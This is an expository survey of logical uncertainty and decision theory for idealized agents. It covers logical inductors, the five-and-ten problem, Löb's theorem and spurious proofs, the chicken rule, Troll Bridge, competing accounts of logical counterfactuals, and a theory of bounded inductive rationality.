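Prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences. The day-n prices of the three sentences stating that the program returns 0, 1 and 2 on input n have a sum that converges to $1 as n grows, even if there is no way to tell which sentence is true. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, and a program can list the groups in polynomial time, the prices in each group eventually add up to about $3.

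Another theorem shows that, among sentences priced near 80 cents on their own day, the proportion of true ones converges to about 80%, provided it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't. One remote digit of pi decides the first sentence, another decides the next 10 sentences, another the next 100, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each sentence credence 1/2. But the sentences in a block are all true or all false, and each new block makes up more than 90% of the sentences so far. At the end of every block, the proportion of true sentences is therefore above 90% or below 10%, which makes the agent look badly calibrated.

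Calibration alone is a weak property, because an agent whose 80-cent sentences are true less than 80% of the time could correct the average by pricing some certain truths at 80 cents too. A stronger theorem shows that no efficient method of selecting sentences, even one that uses the prices, finds sentences whose prices stay too high or too low on average. This theorem also requires the relevant frequencies to converge.

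### Pricing the digits of pi

Let A_n now be the sentence "the digit of pi at position 10^n is even", so that D is A_100. A_n is quick to write down, but nobody knows how to find the digit in time polynomial in n. The record calculation of 314 trillion digits settles only the first 14 sentences.

By the theorem on statistical patterns, P_n(A_n) converges to 1/2 if half of these sentences are true in the long run and the same holds for every infinite subsequence that a trader could select, with or without using the prices.

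To see why, suppose an agent prices every A_n at 97 cents. A trader sells one share of the current day's sentence, waits until the deductive process settles it, and then sells a share of whichever sentence is then current. Over 100 sales, the trader takes in $97 and pays out about $50, a gain of about 47 cents a sale. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its risk stays bounded as its profit grows without limit. If the agent priced the sentences at 40 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The agent's prices must approach 50 cents to keep both traders from making unlimited profits.

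The assumption about the digits is unproved. If it fails because some quick rule predicts them, a trader can use the rule and the prices will come to reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues' own example uses digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even the long calculation behind the prices presumably doesn't help predict those digits.

The trader in this example is extremely slow. If the deductive process settles A_n on day 10^n, a trader that starts on day 1 makes its second sale on day 10, its third on day 10^10 and its fourth on a day whose number has more than ten billion digits. Cleverer traders could correct the prices sooner, but the theorem gives no bound on how long the correction takes.

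### One question at a time

The owner of the ticket on D wants a good price for A_100, and the theorems don't provide one. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, or hold D at 97 cents for the first billion days, and the prices would still satisfy the criterion. The rules in the previous section allowed an agent to give D a credence of 0.97 for no reason. A logical inductor can still do this for D, though it can't do it forever for the whole sequence of digits.

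There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function would let a program decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. The program would search for a proof while checking whether the price ever falls outside a margin after the stated day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the check eventually finds a margin that the price falls outside, which shows that the sentence is not a theorem.

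The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Every day it simulates a longer list of traders and then searches through possible prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations. The basic method of that theory, combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is now common in machine learning. They suggest using a small set of fast traders on a narrow subject and finding the prices approximately, but they did not test this.

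Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* still offers logical induction as one way to assign credences to unproved statements. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related idea for settings with several learning agents. Its predictor consults an oracle, which answers certain questions, and those answers must correctly describe the predictor itself. A fixed-point argument shows that such a predictor and oracle exist. But this predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next in a string of symbols, so it does not directly replace a method for assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic.

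### Seventeen things to ask of a reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

| Property | What it requires | Does the algorithm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can compute the credences and refine them | Yes |
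| Coherence in the limit | The final credences obey the probability axioms | Yes |
| Approximate coherence | Credences fit known relations before any proof | Yes |
| Learning of statistical patterns | Credences match the frequency of similar truths | Yes |
| Calibration | About 80% of claims held at 0.8 are true | Yes |
| Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Yes |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Positive credence in every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
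| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions as good as Solomonoff's, up to a constant factor | Yes |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional credences that behave well | Yes |
| Introspection | Accurate beliefs about one's own credences | Yes |
| Self-trust | Confidence in one's later credences | Yes |
| Approximate inexploitability | No practical Dutch book | Yes |
| Gaifman inductivity | Credence in a general claim approaches 1 as one sees all its instances hold | No |
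| Efficiency | Fast enough to use | No |
| Decision rationality | Effort goes to the questions that matter for a choice | No |
| Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| Use of old evidence | Credit for a new theory that explains known facts | Unclear |

Many of the properties marked "yes" hold only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves them.

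No computable method whose credences are coherent in the limit can satisfy Gaifman inductivity. For example, given any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows, but its price for "arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1 even in the limit.

The failure on decision rationality means that the ticket holder can't direct the algorithm to work on D. In the comments on Yuan's article, David Corfield objects that this leaves out one of the most interesting matters, what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, which he thinks comes largely from analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replies that a logical inductor will learn from an analogy if it takes the form of two quickly listed sequences whose matching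 members are usually true or false together. Mike Shulman doubts that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written that way. Benson-Tilsen answers that if mathematicians' creative leaps come from some mental procedure, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it too. Even if that's right, it doesn't establish when the trader would affect the price of a given conjecture.

Counterpossible questions matter for agents that compare actions they will not take. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind that other conjectures ruled out. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its negation by logic alone. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers before a proof is found, because its prices must still allow for both outcomes, but no theorem guarantees this.

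With old evidence, such as Mercury's orbit, the algorithm gets better at finding patterns in facts it already has. But it finds them by enumerating every polynomial-time trader, which explains little about how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

### Why there is no prior to go back to

A faster algorithm would still leave a difficulty for an agent that has to make choices. With a physical coin, an agent that follows UDT can use its credences from before the toss, which treat heads and tails as separate cases, to calculate the expected value of each policy.

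A logical inductor offers no such starting point. The algorithm calculates its day-100 prices from the price history, a longer list of theorems and a larger set of traders, not by conditioning its day-1 prices on the theorems published since. On day 1 only one trader is active, and every sentence it doesn't trade has a price of 0. Most of the conditional credences the agent would need from that day therefore involve dividing by zero.

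Later prices can also be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that on day 17 prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the credence in A given B 1,200 percent. They cap such values at 100 percent. They also prove that conditioning each day's prices on an extra axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. But this involves conditioning a new set of prices every day, so it doesn't supply a fixed prior either.

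The limiting prices don't help, because they give every theorem credence 1 and leave no doubt about D. Suppose instead that an inductor is given only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and no theorems of arithmetic. Its limiting prices would leave D uncertain. They would also give positive credence to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, which would protect an agent that conditionalized on those theorems from endless trolling. A suitable prior therefore exists in principle, but, as the results on trolling showed, no program can compute it.

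A logical inductor does trust its later credences. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time, the day-n price of the nth sentence comes to match the price the inductor expects to set on a chosen later day. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 95 cents, its current credence in that sentence is at least 0.95. This is the looser kind of approval that Demski distinguished from conditionalization. It gives an agent a reason to rely on tomorrow's credences, but it doesn't give the agent a way to work out tomorrow what a policy was worth before the calculation.

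An agent could store one day's prices and use them to judge policies, but it would have to choose the day. Late prices may already reflect the digit, and early ones may be badly wrong about mathematics. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an essay on updateless decision theory, objects that an agent bound by its early logical beliefs could follow a bad strategy forever because of one old mathematical mistake.

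## How can an agent compare actions when its own choice is a logical fact?

An agent deciding whether to buy the $4 ticket on the remote digit of pi has to compare what it would get by buying with what it would get by declining. But if the agent is a program, its choice is a logical fact. Suppose the program returns "buy" when it receives the offer. Then "the program returns 'decline'" is false in the same way that "1 + 1 = 3" is false, and any conclusion follows logically from it.

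*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats decision theories as different ways of imagining a world in which a deterministic agent does something it doesn't do. Evidential decision theory does this by conditioning on the action. But if an agent has already worked out that it will buy, it assigns probability 0 to declining, so its expected utility conditional on declining is 0/0, which is undefined. Limited computing power doesn't remove this problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is unsure about much of logic may still work out its own choice before it acts.

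### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a program A and its surroundings as a program U, which returns the value of the bill that A takes. A has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y". It returns 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and 10 otherwise.

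If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though its method looks like a safe way to end up with $10. To see why, let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose the agent's axioms prove P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
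4. A doesn't return 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The argument so far proves only that a proof of P would make P true. But this is enough to prove P, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: whenever the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P", they also prove P.

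To prove Löb's theorem, let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P", which can be written in arithmetic using a standard technique for self-reference. Suppose S is provable. The axioms can verify any proof, so they prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. By step 5, P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. So S is provable, and P follows.

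The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though nothing in it is false. "If A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true because A doesn't return 10, and "if A returns 10, then U returns a million" is true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is to treat such a statement as information about what the $10 bill is worth. A longer search doesn't correct the mistake, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't correct it either, because the agent never takes the $10.

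The agent's default action matters in this example, but changing it doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the agent instead searches short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for each bill. It will take the $10, because the true payoffs have a short proof from U's code. But if we replace U with a more roundabout program that provably does the same thing, that proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

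People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might say they would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd prediction does no harm because the $10 is the better choice. But a formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about the better action, which keeps it from ever choosing that action.

No real agent can be certain of its own behaviour, because its hardware might fail, so its conditional credences are well defined. But EDT can still use them to recommend the worse action. Suppose an agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and the damage costs $8 to repair. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects to end up with $2, so EDT recommends the $5. An undamaged agent that follows this recommendation takes the $5, so it remains true that only a damaged agent takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein raise this kind of case against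 EDT, because the conditional credences reflect what might in fact cause the agent to act differently, which is irrelevant to whether acting differently is a good idea.

### A bet that never comes due

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) reproduces the failure with a logical inductor, so it doesn't depend on proofs. Each day, the agent uses the inductor's prices to calculate its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff.

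A trader in this market can make a conditional bet. Suppose the price of "the agent takes $10" is 20 cents and the price of "the agent takes $10 and receives $10" is 10 cents, so the conditional credence is 1/2. The trader sells one share of the second statement and buys half a share of the first, at no net cost. If the agent takes the $10 and receives $0, the trader gains 50 cents. If it takes the $10 and receives $10, the trader loses 50 cents. If it takes the $5, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

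Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets enough to keep the expected payoff from taking $5 at about $5 and the expected payoff from taking $10 well below that. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled because the agent didn't take the $10, so it keeps its money and makes the same bets the next day. A trader that correctly valued the $10 could not profit by betting the other way, because its conditional bets would be cancelled too. The logical induction criterion rules out only prices that a trader can exploit, so it permits this mistake to continue forever.

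One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested making the market always give each action at least a small credence. That doesn't help, because the trader loses money only when the agent takes the $10, whatever credence the market gave that action.

The example shows that some logical inductors fail, but not that a typical one would. The five-and-ten problem itself isn't hard to fix in this setting. If the inductor's prices follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and give proved statements credence 1, the agent can use its proofs about how much it gets for taking each bill. Garrabrant is concerned about choices whose payoffs the agent can't prove and has to estimate from past cases, because it has no past cases for an action it never takes.

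### Forced exploration

The agent can get the missing cases by exploring. On a small fraction ε of days, it ignores its estimates and picks an action pseudorandomly. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent explores and takes the $10, and the agent comes to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration days as a separate kind of case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if the agent becomes too sure it will take one action, it should take another.

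The obvious drawback is that some actions are too dangerous to try. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.1% in each decision has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 decisions.

A less obvious problem is that exploration shows what happens when an agent acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft from rare random exploration might go unpunished, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may see no point in punishing a one-off, but the interviewer would not hire an agent whose ordinary policy was to steal.

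Garrabrant turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has the same credences as the agent. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5. Suppose the reward is $100 multiplied by the predictor's credence that the agent will take the $5, and the agent departs from its usual choice on 1% of days.

| Agent's usual choice | Predictor's credence in $5 | Payoff from taking $5 | Payoff from taking $10 |
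|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 gets $104 on most days. When it explores by taking the $10, it gets $5 more, because the predictor didn't know it was going to explore, so it learns to take the $10. The predictor's credence then falls, and the agent ends up with $11 on most days and only $6 when it experiments with the $5. Each comparison the agent makes is accurate but holds the prediction fixed, even though the prediction depends on the agent's usual choice.

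A predictor that could foresee exploration would solve this particular problem by rewarding exploratory choices of the $5, so the agent could learn their full value. But agents often have to deal with others of about their own ability. Garrabrant notes that the same kind of agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. The agent does better when it defects at random because the opponent can't anticipate it, and by the time the agent defects regularly, it regards the opponent's response as unrelated to its own choice.

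### The chicken rule

The corresponding repair for agents that search for proofs is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. So if its axioms are consistent, no such proof can exist, and the agent can't conclude anything about an action merely from the fact that it won't take it. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, which rediscovered the rule, states that under it any proof that the agent will not take an action must be longer than the proof of what the action leads to.

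In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocks step 2 of the argument. Even if the agent found a proof of P, the rule might make it take the $10. This would happen only if the axioms were inconsistent, but the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't rule this out. They therefore no longer prove that a proof of P would make P true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that for one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

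Some agents play chicken without an explicit rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that works through the outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a statement has a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that provably yields $10. If the axioms proved that it would not take the $5, they would also prove "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10", since a false premise implies anything. The agent could then take the $5 because of that second proof, which would contradict the first. So if the axioms are consistent, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10.

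This protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best option for a program that always returns "Low". Returning "High" would yield 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The axioms prove that the program never returns "Medium", and therefore that returning "Medium" would yield 3, so the procedure may recommend "Medium".

Assuming an oracle also removes much of the original problem. The agent could use the oracle to find out whether "the digit at position 10^100 is even" has a proof, so it would have no doubt about the ticket. Without the oracle, the agent can't prove that buying gains $6 or that it loses $4, and a procedure that compares only provable payoffs can't use a credence of 1/2. The same limitation applies when outcomes involve chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

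### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem that comes from results by Sam Eisenstat and was analysed in detail by Demski, is designed to defeat these repairs. An agent can stay where it is, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up only if the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put if there is a tie.

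Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". Suppose the axioms prove Q and the agent crosses anyway. It must then have also proved a better payoff for crossing. The axioms would therefore prove two different payoffs for crossing, and also that the agent crosses, so they would be inconsistent. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and the payoff would be −10. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem the axioms prove Q. The agent can also prove that the payoff for staying is 0, so it stays.

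Refusing to cross is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The decision also looks wrong when the agent uses credences. Suppose the agent follows EDT, gives credence 0 to anything the axioms refute, and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if its credence in crossing is 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The same argument makes the agent certain that it will lose 10 if it crosses. Since it gives no credence to gaining 10 by crossing, it would refuse to cross even if the loss were reduced to one millionth.

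Exploration fails in the same way if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Demski says an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He doesn't write out the proof for this case.

One reply is that the agent's reasoning is sound, because the troll punishes any agent that crosses for a bad reason, and the agent has no guarantee that its reasons are good. Demski answers by comparing the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. The player shouldn't reason that only a madman would play it, and that a madman would play the rest of the game badly. The player has to work out what the move does before judging whether it would be mad to play it.

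An agent that respects proofs will refuse to cross the bridge whatever its initial credences. An agent that learns only from payoffs may also refuse if it starts out reluctant and sees the bridge explode every time it experiments, but it will cross if it starts out optimistic. The troll may be unfair in targeting whatever device the agent uses to consider actions it wouldn't normally take, but that doesn't fully explain why the first agent always refuses. The chicken rule was supposed to stop an agent from rejecting actions because of circular proofs, and here it makes such a proof possible.

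### Changing what the program returns

One way to avoid circular proofs would be to give logical counterfactuals a meaning that doesn't reduce to logical implication. Such a counterfactual would hold the agent's program fixed and change only its output and whatever ought to change as a result.

The best case for thinking that such statements make sense comes from mathematics. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers the validity problem, which is to determine which sentences of basic predicate logic are true under every interpretation. No program can solve it. Still, it seems true that if a program could solve it, a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine which programs eventually stop. And it seems false that a program could then also decide every truth of arithmetic. The usual account of counterfactuals makes both claims true because their premise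 is impossible.

Computability theorists can distinguish the two claims precisely by asking what else a program could compute if it had an oracle for the validity problem. To evaluate the actions it doesn't take, an agent would need a similar way to specify what changes and what stays the same.

The answer looks clear in easy cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT holds the other player's choice fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so CDT defects. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent should instead suppose that the shared program returns a different action. Both players' actions then change together, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

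It is much harder to say what should change when the other program isn't identical. That program might compute the same thing in another programming language, or copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. It might use a rough model of the agent without containing the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein admit they don't know which laws of logic the imagined world should break, or even whether the question has an answer.

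*Operationalizing FDT* recently proposed a way to make this comparison. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative of UDT in which the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. The essay represents logical facts as points in a graph, with arrows from each fact to the facts it helps determine. To evaluate a choice, the agent forgets any observations downstream of the choice, cuts the arrows leading into the choice, and then conditions on it. EDT only conditions on the choice.

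The essay uses Parfit's hitchhiker to show why forgetting matters. A driver who can predict a stranded agent's behaviour takes the agent to town only if it will pay on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment costs 1. An agent that remembers it has reached town sees no benefit in paying, but one that forgets this compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing, and pays.

The arrows are supposed to come from patterns in the agent's credences, such as two facts becoming independent once a third is known. But an agent that already knows the facts no longer has these patterns in its credences. The essay suggests going back to an earlier state of a logical inductor, but then one has to choose which day to go back to. Another suggestion is to call two facts related if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. A commenter objects that this can't detect facts that tend to exclude each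 other, because proving one statement never makes another harder to prove. The procedure also starts from an intuitive guess about the graph, which the essay says a proper formalization would have to remove. For now, the procedure helps a person analyse a decision problem but doesn't tell an agent how to construct the graph by itself.

### Being a different program

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor tries to avoid impossible worlds. Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that A returns X. If the robot asks what would have happened had A returned Y, it is asking about an impossibility. Taylor's preferred answer is that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different source code, perhaps B, and would have seen B when it looked.

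This makes spurious proofs harmless. A proof that A returns 5 doesn't show that some other program would get $0 by returning 10. The agent no longer needs a chicken rule to stop it from knowing its own choice, since it can be certain what A does and still consider what would happen if it were a different program.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now has implications for its past. If its code was B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Demski objects that this could make the imagined worlds too different from the real one. Suppose going left has always paid $10 and going right has always paid $5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having a program that would go right after all that experience. The most plausible world containing such a program might be one where payoffs vary widely and going right pays $100. The agent might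 then go right because of a payoff that doesn't exist in its own world.

Taylor replies that the logical counterfactual is even stranger, because the agent must suppose that a program that reliably picks the best option picks the worse one, when it is easier to believe that the program wasn't so reliable. Taylor seems right about which supposition is more believable, but this doesn't answer Demski's objection. A believable explanation of why an agent went right can still be a bad guide to what the agent would gain by going right here. Taylor acknowledges that the theory isn't worked out and that some ways of choosing the alternative program could still fail at Troll Bridge. The theory's main advantage is that no contradiction prevents it from being completed.

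Taylor's essay also considers the more radical view that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the agent uses ordinary "if, then" statements, which remain informative while it is unsure of its choice. Spurious proofs are again a danger. A faster observer that already knows the choice will also find all statements about the alternatives trivially true, so the two may be unable to agree on whether the agent chose well.

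### Treating the choice as evidence

EDT compares actions using only conditional credences, without special counterfactuals or alternative source code. Some of its defenders have recently argued that these credences already account for logical correlation. An agent that learns its model of the world from experience has no reason to treat logical facts separately from physical ones. When it conditions on its own choice, its credences about similar programs change too, and a designer would have to take extra steps to prevent this.

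*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* gives this view its most persuasive example. Real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, and two of them will probably do so in different ways, so their outputs are separate logical facts. A logical counterfactual that changes one output leaves the other unchanged, so each agent defects, as under CDT. With conditional credences, agents can cooperate even if they only partly resemble each other. If an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has expected value 2q and defecting has expected value 3 − 2q, so it cooperates whenever q is above 3/4. A defender of logical counterfactuals could draw an arrow from the ideal theory to both approximations and let each agent reason as if it controlled the ideal. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the agent would then have any real influence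 over the other player or would only be pretending to.

The usual objection to EDT is that it confuses signs of good outcomes with causes of them. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor that gives a scandal a 0.4% chance and would lose $150 million if it happened. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the investor would pay $100 million if a message asked for it. The researcher sends the message only if exactly one of these is true: the scandal will happen, or the investor would pay. After reading the message, an investor that follows EDT reasons that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. Its expected loss before any message arrives is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an investor that always refuses.

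This example is a stronger objection to choosing after updating on the message than to using conditional credences. An agent that used conditional credences to compare whole policies before receiving any message would choose to refuse. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical version in which the agent has no time to do this, because very early in its life it proves that either it will soon die or it will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is then excellent news even if it has no effect on survival. The essay expresses doubt that an agent could ever prove this without some real dependence between burning the money and surviving, and nobody has shown that one could.

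Defenders of EDT also reply to the cosmic ray problem that the agent should condition on its reasoning having reached a certain conclusion, not on its body having performed a certain action, because a cosmic ray that interferes afterwards is no evidence about whether the conclusion was right. But this doesn't help an agent that can predict its own conclusion. That agent still divides by zero when it conditions on a conclusion it is certain it won't reach, or else it has to explore and learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably.

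Troll Bridge is a further difficulty. If the axioms prove "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", then the agent's credence in crossing without an explosion is 0. The usual formula for conditional credence then makes the agent certain of an explosion given that it crosses. In comments on Taylor's essay, Demski proposes treating conditional credences as basic instead of calculating them by division, an approach the philosopher Alan Hájek has defended on other grounds. The agent could then accept the proof and still expect crossing to be safe. Demski thinks a version of EDT built this way could handle both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem.

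Demski has also worried that weakening the link between conditional credences and logic looks unprincipled, because an agent that strengthened it again would seem to reason better but would make worse decisions. Once conditional credences are no longer calculated by dividing unconditional ones, an agent that expects to take the $5 also needs some other reason to believe that the $10 bill is worth $10.

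## Can an agent learn to decide well by repetition alone?

An agent that doesn't know what the $10 bill is worth could take it and find out. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop this idea into a theory of rational choice that doesn't require the agent to be logically omniscient. They set a standard for how an agent facing an endless series of decisions must learn from the results, without trying to say whether any single decision is correct.

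In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options it didn't pick have no defined reward. The agent tries to get a high reward in the current round and ignores any effect its choice has on later rounds.

### Promises and tests

Each time the agent chooses an option, it also estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis is a program that likewise outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The designer chooses which hypotheses the agent must consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

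Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two requirements:

- It doesn't overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards may be above zero for a while, but not by any fixed amount forever.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must fall without limit.

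So the agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a higher reward only if the hypothesis keeps delivering less than it promised. The agent must therefore test such a hypothesis infinitely often, though the tests can become rare. It doesn't have to test a hypothesis that accurately promises 1/3 when another option reliably yields 2/3.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid ever receiving a better offer by always estimating 1. To meet both, its estimates must be at least as high as every reliable promise, and its rewards must on average be at least as high as its estimates.

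If the agent dropped the promises and followed whichever hypothesis had the highest average reward per test, it could favor a worse hypothesis. Suppose the options are 0.3 and 0.4 on odd days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on even days. One hypothesis always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the larger number if neither is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first only on odd days and the second only on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises correct for this because the first hypothesis can promise 0.9 on even days, and the agent can't keep rejecting that promise without testing it on days when it applies.

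### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with an account balance of zero. In each auction, it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

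Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total allowance across all hypotheses in a round shrinks towards zero.

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so no account goes below zero. The winning bids can therefore exceed the rewards by no more than the total allowance. The total allowance over the first million rounds is less than 24, so the agent overestimates by less than 0.00003 a round on average. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate must have too little money to bid what it promises, or it would have won the auction. Since its allowances grow without limit, it must have lost them in rounds where the reward was smaller than it had promised.

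The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Without the extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never choose the recommended option.

### Repeated bets on pi

In round t of the theory's version of the bet on pi, the agent chooses between a sure payment x and a ticket that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2^t is 1, and nothing otherwise. With x = 0.4, this is like choosing between keeping $4 and buying the $10 ticket.

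1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate is at least x.
2. Another recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average and the record keeps improving. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same is true of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
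3. In the limit, the agent's estimate is at least the larger of x and 1/2. Since it can't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by buying the ticket when x is below 1/2 and taking the sure payment when x is above 1/2, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

Like the result for logical inductors, this assumes that no quick rule predicts the digits.

Learning can be very slow. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always bids 0.4 for the sure payment, and the one that recommends the ticket is tenth. The tenth hypothesis can't win an auction until it has saved more than 0.4, which takes over 10^17 rounds with the allowance above. If its first ticket loses, it has to start saving again. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce the first wait to about 430 rounds, but raise the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds from 24 to about 3,300.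 The agent would also test bad hypotheses more often.

The theory also assumes that the agent receives its reward before the next round, whereas a logical inductor can wait for a proof to settle its bets. The record calculation of pi would settle only the first 49 of this agent's bets, and position 10^100 comes up after round 332.

### Choosing without counterfactuals

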